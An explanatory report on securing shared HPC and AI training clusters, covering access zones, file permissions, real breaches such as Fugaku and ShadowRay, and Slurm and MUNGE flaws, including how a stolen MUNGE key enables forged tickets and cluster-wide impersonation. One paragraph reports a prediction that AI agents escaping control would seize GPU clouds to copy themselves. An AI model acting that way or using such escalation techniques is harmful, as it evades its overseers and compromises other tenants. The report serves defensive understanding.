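# Security of high-performance computing and AI training clusters: threats, controls and their performance cost

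## What is a shared AI or HPC cluster, and what separates its users?

A high-performance computing (HPC) cluster is a set of computers that work together on large calculations, connected by a network fast enough to make them behave like a single machine. Weather services use clusters to run forecasts, physicists to simulate fusion plasmas, and AI developers to train models. Each computer that runs users' work is called a compute node, and a cluster can have from a few nodes to tens of thousands. Because clusters are so expensive, most serve many users, projects or paying customers at once. Each of these is usually called a tenant, and tenants should not see one another's data.

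National supercomputers and the clusters that train AI models are now built much alike. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) lists the equipment of three national machines used to train a language model: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Their chips come from different makers, but nodes in all three have several accelerators, which are processors specialised for parallel arithmetic (nearly always GPUs, as they are here). All three machines also have a fast internal network and a parallel file system, which spreads storage over many servers and makes it accessible from every node at once.

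### One job, from login to result

The training of the Swiss language model Apertus is a useful example to follow because *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail, including file sizes. Apertus was trained on Alps, the flagship machine of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The largest part of Alps has 2,688 nodes with four GPUs each, and weather and climate researchers, among others, use the same system.

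A member of the team logs in over the internet to a login node, an ordinary Linux server where many people edit files, compile programs and prepare jobs at the same time. Training cannot run there, so the user submits a script to the scheduler, the software that decides which nodes each job runs on and starts it there. Slurm is the common scheduler on supercomputers, and many AI clusters use Kubernetes, which comes from commercial clouds. The script specifies a number of nodes and a length of time, and the job waits in a queue until enough nodes are free. The scheduler then starts the program on each of them under the user's account.

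Before a job started on Alps, Slurm made sure it could use at least 90% of a node's GPU memory. A fault in how Linux and the GPU driver interacted had left old file contents in that memory, and training runs kept crashing for lack of space. Sanitisation means clearing one job's traces from a node and its accelerators before the next job starts. It is important for security, but CSCS's motive on Alps was to stop the crashes.

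The program comes in a container, a package that runs isolated from other programs but shares the host's kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and decides what each program may do. The Apertus users brought their own containers, some of them about 20 GB. A program in a fully isolated container could not have reached the GPUs or the fast network, so the CSCS software adds the host's libraries and device files for both when it starts a container.

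Jobs on a shared cluster often read their data from the same storage, so they can slow each other down. The training text for the Apertus language model was about 63 TB, stored in some 2,800 large files on Lustre, a widely used parallel file system. Thousands of processes read these files at once. Other users' jobs on the same storage slowed the training so unpredictably that the team moved the dataset to faster solid-state drives. The load from the team's own text preparation also made the file system less available to other users.

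In each training step, every GPU processes its own portion of the text and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) should change. The GPUs have to combine their gradients before the next step can start, so one slow node delays the whole run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) traces this traffic on a cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs. The eight GPUs inside a node exchange data over direct links, and the nodes exchange gradients over InfiniBand, a network that gives each node 3.2 terabits per second.

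At such speeds, the operating system would be a bottleneck if it handled every message. Clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory over the network without involving the other machine's operating system.

Hardware fails often enough to interrupt any long training run. According to Lablup, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Training jobs therefore regularly write a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state, to shared storage, and restart from the latest one after a failure. The Apertus training run saved one every 250 steps. After roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, the result was the last checkpoint, a set of files on storage that the team shared with other users of Alps.

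### The four zones

The standard division of an HPC system into zones comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Special Publication 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), defines four zones by function. A companion document, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security requirements ("controls") to these machines. The draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) specified who may enter each zone, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May.

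| Zone | What is in it | Who may enter, under the draft overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data-transfer nodes, web portals | All account holders, including administrators |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration, identity services, logs | Administrators only |
| Computing | Compute nodes, accelerators, fast network | Administrators, and users whose job has nodes from the scheduler, on those nodes only |
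| Data storage | Parallel file systems, long-term archives | Administrators only; users reach their files through the mounted file system |

The Apertus job uses all four zones, but its owner can log in to only two of them. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Administrators reach the management zone by a separate path, such as a gateway machine with its own login.

The zones keep users off the scheduler's servers and the storage servers. They do much less to separate users from one another, because two tenants running jobs on neighbouring nodes are both allowed in the computing zone and both see the same file system.

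### Accounts and permissions

Ordinary Linux access controls do most of the separating between those two tenants. Every account has a user number and belongs to one or more numbered groups. Every file has an owner, a group, and permissions that set what the owner, the group and everybody else may do with it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel compares the program's user and group numbers with the file's and allows or refuses the request. According to Guo and colleagues, file permissions and the operating system's enforcement are often the only boundaries between users.

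Suppose the tenant with user number 5001 keeps checkpoints in a directory that only the owner may read. If tenant 5002 starts a job on another node and tries to open them, that node's kernel denies access because the user number doesn't match. The check happens on the node that makes the request, and the storage servers generally accept whatever user number that node reports. The owner can also change the permissions. If tenant 5001 makes the directory readable by everybody, every account on the cluster can read it, whatever institution the account belongs to.

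Prout, Reuther and colleagues, who run MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputers, note in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) that users can by default see each other's running processes and queued jobs, which can reveal names, commands and directory paths. Most schedulers also put jobs from several users on one node unless an administrator configures them not to.

Many sites limit logins to the nodes. On the small research cluster that *Dalek* (2025) describes, users can log in to a node only while they have it reserved, and the system closes their sessions when the reservation ends. But their home directories are visible on all nodes, and each node also has a local disk area that keeps its contents after a job finishes. Only the permission bits on those files prevent the node's next user from reading them.

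Separating users by their Linux user and group numbers is less reliable on the hardware and software of modern AI clusters. Slingshot, the network in Alps, LUMI and Frontier, checks these numbers when a program requests access to a protected virtual network. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) explains that containers make this check unreliable, because a user can have administrator rights inside a container and take on any number there. Correcting the network driver would help with Slurm but not with Kubernetes, which has its own identity system and runs all its containers under one Linux user. User and group numbers don't cover GPU memory at all, because it has no record of who owns which data.

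### Why root on one node can mean root everywhere

Root is the administrator account of a Linux machine. The kernel skips permission checks for root, which can also run programs under any other user's ID. On a cluster, root's power can extend beyond one machine because the rest of the system relies on each node's kernel to report correctly who its users are. Someone with root on a single node may therefore be able to impersonate any tenant to the storage servers and read or change that tenant's files, which can include login keys and programs the tenant will later run on other nodes.

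Hence the warning from Guo and colleagues that someone with root on a single compute node may in effect have it on every machine in the cluster's zones. They put it down to the authority that distributed file systems and cluster software implicitly delegate to each node, and they add that it depends on the configuration. An administrator can, for instance, make the storage servers treat root from a compute node as a nobody. That stops the crudest abuse but not the impersonation of ordinary users. (An outside machine that managed to mount the file system would have much the same power.)

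So tenants on a traditional cluster do not get root, which affects much of everyday practice. Docker, the best-known container software, was developed for servers where the person running the container is also the administrator. Lincoln Laboratory instead chose Apptainer, which runs containers without administrator rights, and the laboratory's users have to build their container images on their own computers.

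A kernel or driver bug that gives an ordinary user root is therefore far worse on a cluster than on an office PC, and clusters can be slow to get fixes. Coles and colleagues describe a kernel bug that kept crashing nodes during the Apertus runs. Linux developers had patched it in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it, so the engineers had to work around it by modifying the GPU driver. Coles and colleagues report the bug as a cause of crashes, not as a security hole, but a security fix might well have waited for the same validation.

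### How this differs from office IT

Users of a cluster compile code that nobody else has seen, change it the same day and run it on hundreds of processors, while an office network has a limited set of approved programs. Prout and colleagues write that "every HPC user is a software developer", though software is not the main expertise of most of them. Many are students, with a new class arriving every autumn. Cluster users may also come from several organisations with different obligations, whereas most people on an office network work for the same employer under the same rules. Much of the software they use is open-source research code, for which CVEs (the public identifiers of known flaws) are not routinely published.

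Guo (2024), in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, lists some standard office rules that the group found inapplicable or unreasonable for HPC systems: scanning for viruses, because the storage is too large; accounting for all software, which he marks as "impossible"; and forbidding users to install programs.

On an office network, traffic passes through the operating system's kernel, which can filter and log it. Cluster traffic sent over RDMA bypasses the kernel and its protections. The standard libraries that parallel programs use to exchange messages also don't encrypt the data or check the identity of the other side.

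Clusters often have no backups of user data because there is too much of it. The fast "scratch" areas where jobs write their output are meant to be temporary, and some sites delete files there once they reach a certain age. Users have to copy out what they want to keep, and someone who deletes the wrong directory may lose it for good.

Most of this results from how institutions buy these machines. They usually specify a parallel file system by bandwidth rather than capacity, and Guo and colleagues describe projects that spend all their money on the single best system they can build, with no spare. Security has to fit in afterwards, and according to Guo and colleagues, users value it only as long as it does not noticeably slow their work. The law does not always counter this pressure. Systems that belong to the US government must follow NIST's risk management framework, with audits, but those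 funded by the National Science Foundation have no such formal requirement.

### What attackers want, and who they are

An AI developer's most obvious target for attackers is the model's weights, because anyone who copies a finished checkpoint gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Research data can be just as valuable, or carry legal duties, as patient records do. Computing time is also worth stealing, and an outage wastes it for everyone. The correctness of results needs protection too, though it is easier to overlook. Someone who can alter a dataset or program on shared storage may be able to corrupt a simulation or model without stopping it, and after a break-in the operators may no longer know which results to trust.

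The most familiar attacker is an outsider with a stolen password or login key. Once logged in, the attacker looks like any other user and has a compiler, a file system full of other people's data and the right to submit jobs. In November 2026 Fugaku, a supercomputer at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, went offline after a suspected breach, according to *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026). Four days after that report, *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that hackers had planted malware and taken the credentials of more than 4,500 users.

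Legitimate users can also do harm, deliberately or by accident. A malicious user can look for files with loose permissions, or for side channels, which leak information through timing and other effects of sharing hardware. During the Apertus project, people launched large web crawls from inside CSCS, and the traffic looked so much like a denial-of-service attack that internet providers raised alarms. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, every other project on the machine would have been affected.

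Insiders differ from users because staff may already have the privileges that an outsider has to gain. States have the money and patience to attack the largest targets. Yee (2026), in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, reported that a seller offered what he said was more than 10 petabytes of data from the supercomputing centre in Tianjin, which serves over 6,000 clients, including some Chinese defence bodies. CNN could not verify the origin of the data, but experts who saw samples thought them genuine. One of them, the security researcher Marc Hofer, thought that probably only state intelligence services had the capacity to work through all the data.

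The AI system itself is a newer possible attacker. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that AI agents that escape control will try to take over a rented GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk*. His warning is a prediction about motive, not a report of an attack.

### Three kinds of cluster

How much separation users need depends on how far they trust one another. At a university or national centre, they are mostly researchers whose identity and institution are known. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes the users of an Austrian cluster as "semi-trusted". Command-line jobs there may run directly on the host, without a container, and projects that need stronger isolation get a virtual machine with its own operating system. Accounts and permissions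 are a defensible choice for colleagues who might be careless but are unlikely to attack each other. They protect less well against a stranger using a colleague's password.

Tenants of a rented GPU cloud may be competitors and know nothing of each other. TechTarget's *How neocloud is influencing network connectivity* explains that the specialised providers, or neoclouds, typically rent out whole machines without a virtual layer, with one ordinary network for user traffic and a second, fast one between the GPUs. Customers generally have root on these machines, so the traditional cluster model, which depends on users never having root, no longer works. The provider has to separate customers outside the operating system, in the network, the storage and the hardware.

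Not all of them seem to manage it. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in November 2026 that he had found only one neocloud with safeguards strong enough to consider for his customers' work, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. This is the judgement of one informed customer.

Cloud tenants must also trust the provider. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that intruders had access for 16 days to Brev, Nvidia's service for renting GPU machines. They may have seen keys to customers' virtual machines, although the investigation found no evidence of misuse. Confidential computing is meant to address this problem with hardware that keeps a program's data encrypted or isolated even from the machine's owner.

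The third kind is a company's or laboratory's own training cluster, where everyone works towards the same model. Its users have little reason to hide data from one another, and the main dangers are an outsider who gets in and a malicious employee. Even so, such a cluster can involve several companies. Five worked together on the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup describes, including the chip supplier and the storage supplier, and all five shared one monitoring system. The cluster's computing, storage and management traffic ran on three physically separate networks. A security engineer would also ask for this separation, but the operators chose it so that one kind of traffic would not slow down another.

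## What attacks on such clusters have actually happened?

Most of the attackers known to have broken into shared clusters used simple methods. They logged in with stolen keys, found a service that its operators had left open to the internet, or already worked for the victim. The modern record of these attacks starts in May 2020, when criminals used European supercomputers for free computing time.

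### Stolen logins

Centres across Europe began shutting out their users in mid-May 2020. HEXUS lists incidents in Bavaria, Dresden and Jülich on one Thursday, and more shutdowns in Munich and Zurich that Saturday. At Jülich the attackers hit three systems, JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS, according to Vumetric's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* (2020). CSCS, which now runs Alps, also cut off outside access to its machines. By the end of May, the attacks had affected nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020).

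The attackers came in over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine. SSH users can prove their identity with a private key file, and anyone with a copy of that file can log in as its owner. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which coordinates research computing across the continent, released samples of the malware. Cado Security, a British firm, studied them and concluded that the attackers had used credentials stolen from university members, according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. HEXUS reports that the credentials came from universities in Canada, China and Poland.

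Clusters are unusually exposed to this kind of theft. A researcher may have accounts at several centres. Login nodes have to accept connections from wherever users are, so a login from a Polish university with a valid key looks like normal scientific collaboration.

An ordinary account can run a mining program, but the job would show up in the queue and use up the real owner's allocation. The attackers seem to have gained root access as well. Cado thought they had done so through CVE-2019-15666, a Linux flaw already public by then, and had then installed software that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency. Mining earns coins by doing very large amounts of calculation, so it is most profitable when someone else pays for the hardware and electricity. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* also includes a claim that the attackers had root in at least one case. In another,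 they had set the mining to run only at night to avoid notice.

EGI's team found that the attackers used some machines for mining and others to relay traffic or serve as tunnels. The relays make sense because compute nodes often can't reach the internet directly, and miners have to send their results out of the cluster.

Much about the 2020 attacks is still unclear. EGI published samples from only two incidents, so the evidence of mining doesn't cover every centre that closed. CSCS said at the time that it did not know what was behind the attack, and HEXUS could not say how much Monero the attackers had made. None of the centres published technical details. There were no reports of stolen research data, but someone with root could have read other users' files, and so little was published that the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none was stolen.

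In February 2021 the security company ESET (2021) described Kobalos, another piece of malware found on research clusters. Its code was tiny and full of tricks. Kobalos ran on Linux, BSD and Solaris, and possibly on AIX and Windows. It stole credentials to spread and let its operators read and write any file on an infected machine, according to Data Center Dynamics. A single command could turn any infected server into a control point for the others.

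While analysing the malware, ESET found a way to identify infected machines remotely, which it used to scan the internet for victims. TechRadar's *This devious Linux malware is targeting supercomputers* reports that ESET's scan found HPC clusters and university servers, among other targets. ESET also worked with security staff at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Nobody established what Kobalos was for. It mined no cryptocurrency, and ESET could not capture its network traffic. ESET called the 2020 mining cases "perhaps unrelated", and the fact that both involved supercomputers and stolen logins is not a good reason to link them. Mining is easy to notice and makes money quickly. A small program that collects passwords and does little else is more like what a spy would install, though that is a guess from its behaviour.

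### Ray and the missing login

The next wave of attacks targeted Ray and needed no stolen key. Ray is an open-source framework that splits a program, such as the training of an AI model, into tasks and spreads them over many machines. Its dashboard is a web page where users can watch the cluster and submit jobs. Ray is in effect a small scheduler, but by default it did not check who was submitting a job. Slurm does, through a helper called MUNGE, which has had flaws too.

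CVE-2023-48022 let anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's dashboard over the network submit a job, which could be any program. An attacker therefore needed only a cluster whose dashboard was exposed to the internet. The attacker could then control its GPUs and read any data, model weights and cloud passwords that Ray's own account could read. Blocking outside access to the dashboard or requiring a login stops the attack. OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

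Oligo Security found attackers using the hole and called the campaign ShadowRay. OffSeq dates this first wave from September 2023 to March 2024. In early November 2025 Oligo found a second wave, which *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes as still active at the time of publication. This time the malware spread by itself. From one hijacked cluster it submitted jobs to other open dashboards, and the clusters it took over joined the attack. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), the attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole data. They also used the machines for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding.

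Oligo and FastNetMon both sell security products, and FastNetMon's specialise in that kind of flood, which is a reason to be careful about the scale of the campaign. Press counts of exposed Ray servers also differ widely, and an exposed server has not necessarily been hijacked. How the attacks worked is much less doubtful, because Ray's maker agrees that the dashboard had no login.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes that this is a flaw. Ray's purpose is to run whatever code its users send, and Anyscale replied that it is meant only for trusted networks, where the network itself should keep strangers out. This position has some logic, since the standard message-passing libraries have the same gap and few people file a CVE against them for it.

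Still, the argument describes the design much better than it justifies the default. If the missing login is not a bug, nobody is obliged to patch it, and a user who installs every update stays exposed. FastNetMon still called the flaw "unpatched" two years after its discovery. Many people who set up Ray are data scientists who want to start a training run and may not know which of their machine's ports can be reached from the internet.

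The network of a shared cluster also can't be treated as trusted, even if it has no internet connection, because tenants with jobs on neighbouring nodes share it. If one tenant starts Ray without further protection, another may be able to send it jobs, which will run with the first tenant's rights. File permissions don't help, because the storage system treats those jobs as the first tenant's.

Ray's developers have since partly addressed the criticism. In late 2025 they added an optional access token, a secret that a client must present before Ray accepts its requests. It was off by default at release, so administrators had to enable it themselves.

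### The intern at ByteDance

An insider with legitimate access carried out the best-known case of sabotage, so a login would not have stopped it. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the intern worked in the commercialisation technology team, which handles advertising. The company confirmed the dismissal only in October, after speculation had spread on Chinese social media.

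The rumours were more dramatic than ByteDance's statement. Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks* describes claims that the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs and gone to jail. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called the online reports of damage exaggerated and inaccurate, and said it had reported the intern to an industry body and handed the matter to the intern's school. Some commenters did not believe the company, and one wrote that malicious code had deliberately sabotaged the training.

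ByteDance has publicly confirmed the dismissal and its date, and has given a reason. It has not confirmed the size of the loss, which it had an obvious interest in making sound small. The method is also unconfirmed. An insider could have used several, including a checkpoint file that runs hidden code when a colleague's program loads it.

The case matters more than the disputed sum suggests, because a team whose model has been quietly sabotaged may spend weeks looking for an accidental bug, whereas operators can remove a miner's program once they find it.

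### The intrusions of 2026

The break-in at the Fugaku supercomputer is the best documented recent case, because RIKEN published two reports within a week. According to the Jiji Press story *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026), the contractor that maintains Fugaku's operations system noticed suspicious traffic on Thursday 12 November 2026. RIKEN confirmed a break-in the next afternoon and took the machine offline early on Saturday. It found signs of access, going back to 10 November, through a public website that shows whether Fugaku is running normally.

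A status page gave the intruders a path into the internal network from which staff run Fugaku. By 14 November RIKEN knew that the intruders had taken a key giving administrator access to Fugaku's servers, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of RIKEN's second report.

They also searched users' home directories for ways into other systems. RIKEN counted 430 stolen credentials for supercomputers and clouds elsewhere. Of these, 233 were private keys without a passphrase, which anyone with the file can use, and the other 197 had a passphrase that the thieves would first have to guess. RIKEN found traces of outside connections made with some of the stolen credentials. Attackers had also used stolen university logins to enter the European centres in 2020.

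The figure of 4,597 people in early news stories combined the 4,222 registered users of Fugaku with 375 users of a second RIKEN machine, whose names and e-mail addresses may have leaked. Udinmwen's figure of more than 4,500 users with stolen credentials therefore looks too high, although the intruders also reached Fugaku users' addresses, telephone numbers and records of the type of identity document each had shown.

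In early December RIKEN told a committee of Japan's education ministry that a combination of settings, not a software flaw, had allowed the unauthorized access to Fugaku, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). If so, how quickly a site installs patches is not a sufficient measure of its security. Fugaku was still offline then. RIKEN had said that it would decide on reopening only after separating public services from the management network and rebuilding servers. This separation is similar to the one NIST recommends between the access and management zones.

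As of 22 November, RIKEN had not said which outside systems the intruders tried to enter or whether they did any harm there. It listed users' research files among the data that may have leaked, but had found no concrete sign that research results had leaked.

South Africa has published much less about the intrusion into parts of its Lengau supercomputer at the end of May 2026. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the science minister, Blade Nzimande, blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system" in a written reply to a member of parliament. He said some components were ageing and their original vendors no longer fully supported them. This explanation is plausible, since supercomputers often outlast the software they depend on, but it does not identify the flaw or how the attackers first got in.

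The alleged theft from the supercomputing centre in Tianjin would be by far the largest of these cases, but it is also the least certain. A seller using the name FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram on 6 February 2026. According to Yee, the samples included documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, said the files were exactly what he would expect from such a centre.

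The account of how the thief got in comes largely from a person who claimed to be the thief. *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach* (Goel, 2026) summarises this account, in which the attacker entered through a compromised VPN domain, part of the service that lets remote users into a private network. A group of automated machines then copied data out for about six months, using several channels at once so that no single one would attract attention.

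The claim is technically plausible. Copying out ten petabytes in six months would take a constant transfer rate of about 640 megabytes per second, or a little over 5 gigabits per second. That is tiny next to the traffic inside a GPU cluster, and a large centre may well have an outside link that could carry it. But it is a lot of traffic for a centre to miss for half a year. Either the monitoring was very poor or the seller exaggerated the amount, and the samples are not enough to tell which.

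### Real break-ins and laboratory attacks

Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on the hardware itself. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads its own memory so intensively that bits flip in another user's memory. Other attacks recover data that an earlier job left on a GPU, or use side channels to infer what another user of the same hardware is computing. None of the investigators or victims quoted on the cases above reported such an attack.

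Attackers have good reason to prefer other routes to hardware attacks, which usually require them to be already running a program on the same machine as the victim, often on the same GPU and sometimes on a particular model of chip. The intruders of 2020 could run programs as soon as they logged in, and a known Linux flaw then apparently gave them root. Attacking the memory chips would have taken longer and gained them less.

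That reasoning is weaker in a rented GPU cloud. A stranger can meet the hardest condition of the laboratory attack, a place next to the victim, by paying the hourly rate. If the provider has handled basic security well, there may be no shared login node to enter and no common file system to search. Once these easier routes are closed, the harder ones start to look worthwhile, particularly to a state that wants one competitor's model.

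These incidents are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each attack route is. A contractor noticed odd traffic at Fugaku, ESET scanned the internet for Kobalos, and a security company was watching for attacks on Ray. The Tianjin data surfaced because somebody tried to sell it. ByteDance commented after rumours had started, and South Africa's minister gave a cause in reply to a question in parliament. Attackers who act quietly and sell nothing publicly are much less likely to appear on such a list.

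Public centres are probably over-represented too, because ministers and parliaments can demand answers from them, though the European centres published no technical details in 2020. Private AI companies and GPU providers have strong reasons to say little unless the law or a leak forces them to, since they don't want to alarm customers and investors.

Hardware attacks are the most likely to have gone unreported, because they are hard to detect. Using a stolen key leaves a login record and a mining program keeps a processor busy, but a side-channel attack may leave no trace. A bit flipped by an attacker looks just like the memory faults that large clusters produce anyway, so an operator will probably restart the job from its last checkpoint and replace the part.

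## What can an attacker do through the job scheduler?

To run users' jobs, a scheduler must be able to start any program on any node under any user's account. An attacker who can send it commands in another user's name can therefore access that user's files and programs without a password. Slurm matters most here because about 65% of HPC clusters use it, according to SchedMD, the Nvidia-owned company that develops it (cited in Lazard, 2026, *Pwning Supercomputers*).

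### How Slurm starts a job

Slurm's central controller, slurmctld, keeps the queue, tracks the state of every node and decides which job runs where. Each compute node runs a second program, slurmd, which waits for work and starts it. SchedMD's *Overview* compares slurmd to a remote shell. An optional third program, slurmdbd, manages an accounting database that records past jobs and can also hold the list of users and the limits on what each may use.

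SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* recommends running the controller under an ordinary service account. But every compute node has a program that takes requests over the network and must run as root, because only root can start each job as the person who submitted it.

Some of those requests come straight from users' commands. When a user launches part of a job, the controller signs a credential that lists the nodes the job may use. The user's command then sends the credential to slurmd on each of those nodes, and slurmd checks the signature. This saves the controller a lot of work on a large machine, but it also lets any user with a job send malformed data to slurmd, which runs as root.

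### One key for the whole cluster

When a request arrives under user ID 5001, Slurm must verify that user 5001 sent it. By default it relies on MUNGE, a small authentication service that runs on every machine in the cluster. The user's command gets a ticket from the local MUNGE service. The ticket contains the user ID, group ID and time, and is sealed with a secret key. The machine that receives the ticket checks the seal with its own copy of the key.

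All the machines use the same key to write and check tickets, so any machine that can check a ticket can also write one. Ordinary users can't read the key file, but anyone who gets the key can write a ticket with any user number, and every node will accept it. The ticket contains no name or password to check the number against.

An attacker with root on one node can read the MUNGE key. Lazard describes how the attacker can then present forged tickets to slurmd on any other node and start jobs there as any user. In the strictest configuration, slurmd refuses to start jobs as root, but the attacker can pose as an administrator who is allowed to run commands as root and gain root that way. Root on a node already lets the attacker impersonate users to the storage servers and access their files. The MUNGE key also lets the attacker run programs as those users across the cluster.

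Lazard writes that operators accept this risk because the nodes are nearly identical, so a flaw that gives root on one would normally give it on all. This reasoning is fair for a software flaw but less convincing when one machine is weaker than the rest, such as a forgotten test node or a researcher's own workstation that can submit jobs directly. SchedMD warns that a user with root on such a workstation could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. Dedicated login nodes, where users have no special rights, remove that danger, but every compute node still needs a copy of the key.

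### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer, Chris Dunlap, announced that an ordinary user could steal the key without root access, which had previously seemed necessary (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). The flaw was a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A malformed message to the local MUNGE program could corrupt its memory and make it leak the part of the key that protects tickets. The attacker needed an account on a machine running any version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. Version 0.5.18 fixed the flaw.

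LEXFO, the French security company that employs Titouan Lazard, found the flaw, which was about 20 years old, while testing a customer's cluster. The auditors had five days, too little time to read the source code of every component, so they used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many slightly broken inputs and checks for crashes. It produced crashes within about 15 minutes. LEXFO developed its demonstration on its own machines because the customer's cluster was in constant use.

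Dunlap's full advisory, which the security team of France's research network reprinted as CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN149* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 and describes the attack as complex. LEXFO's demonstration extracted the key material on a system with the usual modern protections switched on, but did not forge a ticket, which Dunlap considered straightforward in theory. He had no indication that anyone was using the flaw in real attacks.

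The severity score of 7.7 is probably too low for clusters. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at Nvidia, told Slurm administrators to treat the flaw as a local-root exploit, meaning one that gives an ordinary account on a machine full administrator rights. He reasoned that Slurm accepts any credential that MUNGE validates, so an attacker who obtains the MUNGE key also defeats Slurm's security. In *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026), EGI also treated the flaw as more serious than its score. It gave the sites in its federation until 1 April to patch, apply a mitigation or remove the software, and those that ignored the deadline risked suspension. The flaw can also affect two other schedulers, PBS/Torque and HTCondor, if administrators have set them up to use MUNGE.

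To fix the vulnerability, administrators only had to install the new version of MUNGE and restart it on each node, and they could leave Slurm as it was. An administrator at Harvard Medical School worried about having to pause GPU jobs, but others at the Technical University of Denmark, Swarthmore College and elsewhere answered that they had upgraded running clusters without trouble. An administrator still running CentOS 7, a Linux version that is no longer supported, could not build the new package at first, so Dunlap supplied instructions.

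Replacing the key is much harder, but an attacker who stole it before the patch can keep forging tickets afterwards. Every machine needs the same MUNGE key, because a ticket sealed with the old key fails on a machine that has the new one. So administrators have to stop MUNGE on the whole cluster, distribute the new key and restart the service, which affects any running job that needs to authenticate in the meantime. Wickberg wrote that no mechanism exists to do this safely while the cluster is operating.

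The two maintainers disagreed about whether sites should replace their keys. Dunlap advised every site to do so as a precaution, in a planned maintenance window. Wickberg advised against it for sites that installed the fix promptly, because the disruption was certain and theft was unlikely. That seems reasonable for a cluster patched on the first day, but less so for one patched at EGI's deadline seven weeks later, by which time LEXFO had published a detailed account of the flaw. If a fuzzer could find the bug in a quarter of an hour, others may also have found it earlier, and a forged ticket looks the same as a real one. Paul Edmon, one of the administrators who answered Wickberg, planned to change the keys at his site's next regular maintenance. That adds little disruption, because the maintenance disrupts the cluster anyway.

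Sites that used Slurm's built-in authentication, available since version 23.11, instead of MUNGE were unaffected because it is separate code that did not contain the bug. Like MUNGE, it relies on one secret shared by all machines, so an attacker with root on a node should still be able to take the key. Changing keys is easier than with MUNGE because, from version 24.05, Slurm's built-in authentication can accept several at once. Canonical's *Key rotation* describes how an administrator's command adds a new key next to the old one before retiring the old one.

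Administrators cannot change Slurm's type of authentication quickly. According to Slurm's *Authentication Plugins*, they must first let all running jobs finish and stop every part of Slurm. EGI listed the switch as a mitigation, but only for a cluster with no active jobs.

### The Slurm fixes of September 2026

The MUNGE flaw was outside Slurm's own code, but in September 2026 SchedMD released fixes for eight CVEs in Slurm itself. Wickberg lists them in *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* but doesn't say who found them or how. Customers with a support contract learned of them on 19 August and could ask for patches early.

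The best-documented flaw, CVE-2026-65107, involves sbcast, a Slurm tool that copies a file to all of a job's nodes, which is faster than having every node fetch it from shared storage. The flaw arose because Slurm did not verify the user's credential when sbcast copied shared libraries, the pieces of code that programs load when they start. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could alter the list of groups sent with the file and so write to places normally closed to them. This is serious on a cluster that separates projects by group membership, because an attacker who can place a file in another project's directory may only have to wait until a member of that project runs it.

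Several other fixes stop users from crashing Slurm's programs on the nodes with malformed requests. While a node's slurmd daemon is down, the node can't start new jobs, and if the daemon stays down too long, the controller may mark the node as down and kill the jobs running there. Losing one node this way is enough to interrupt a training run that spans hundreds.

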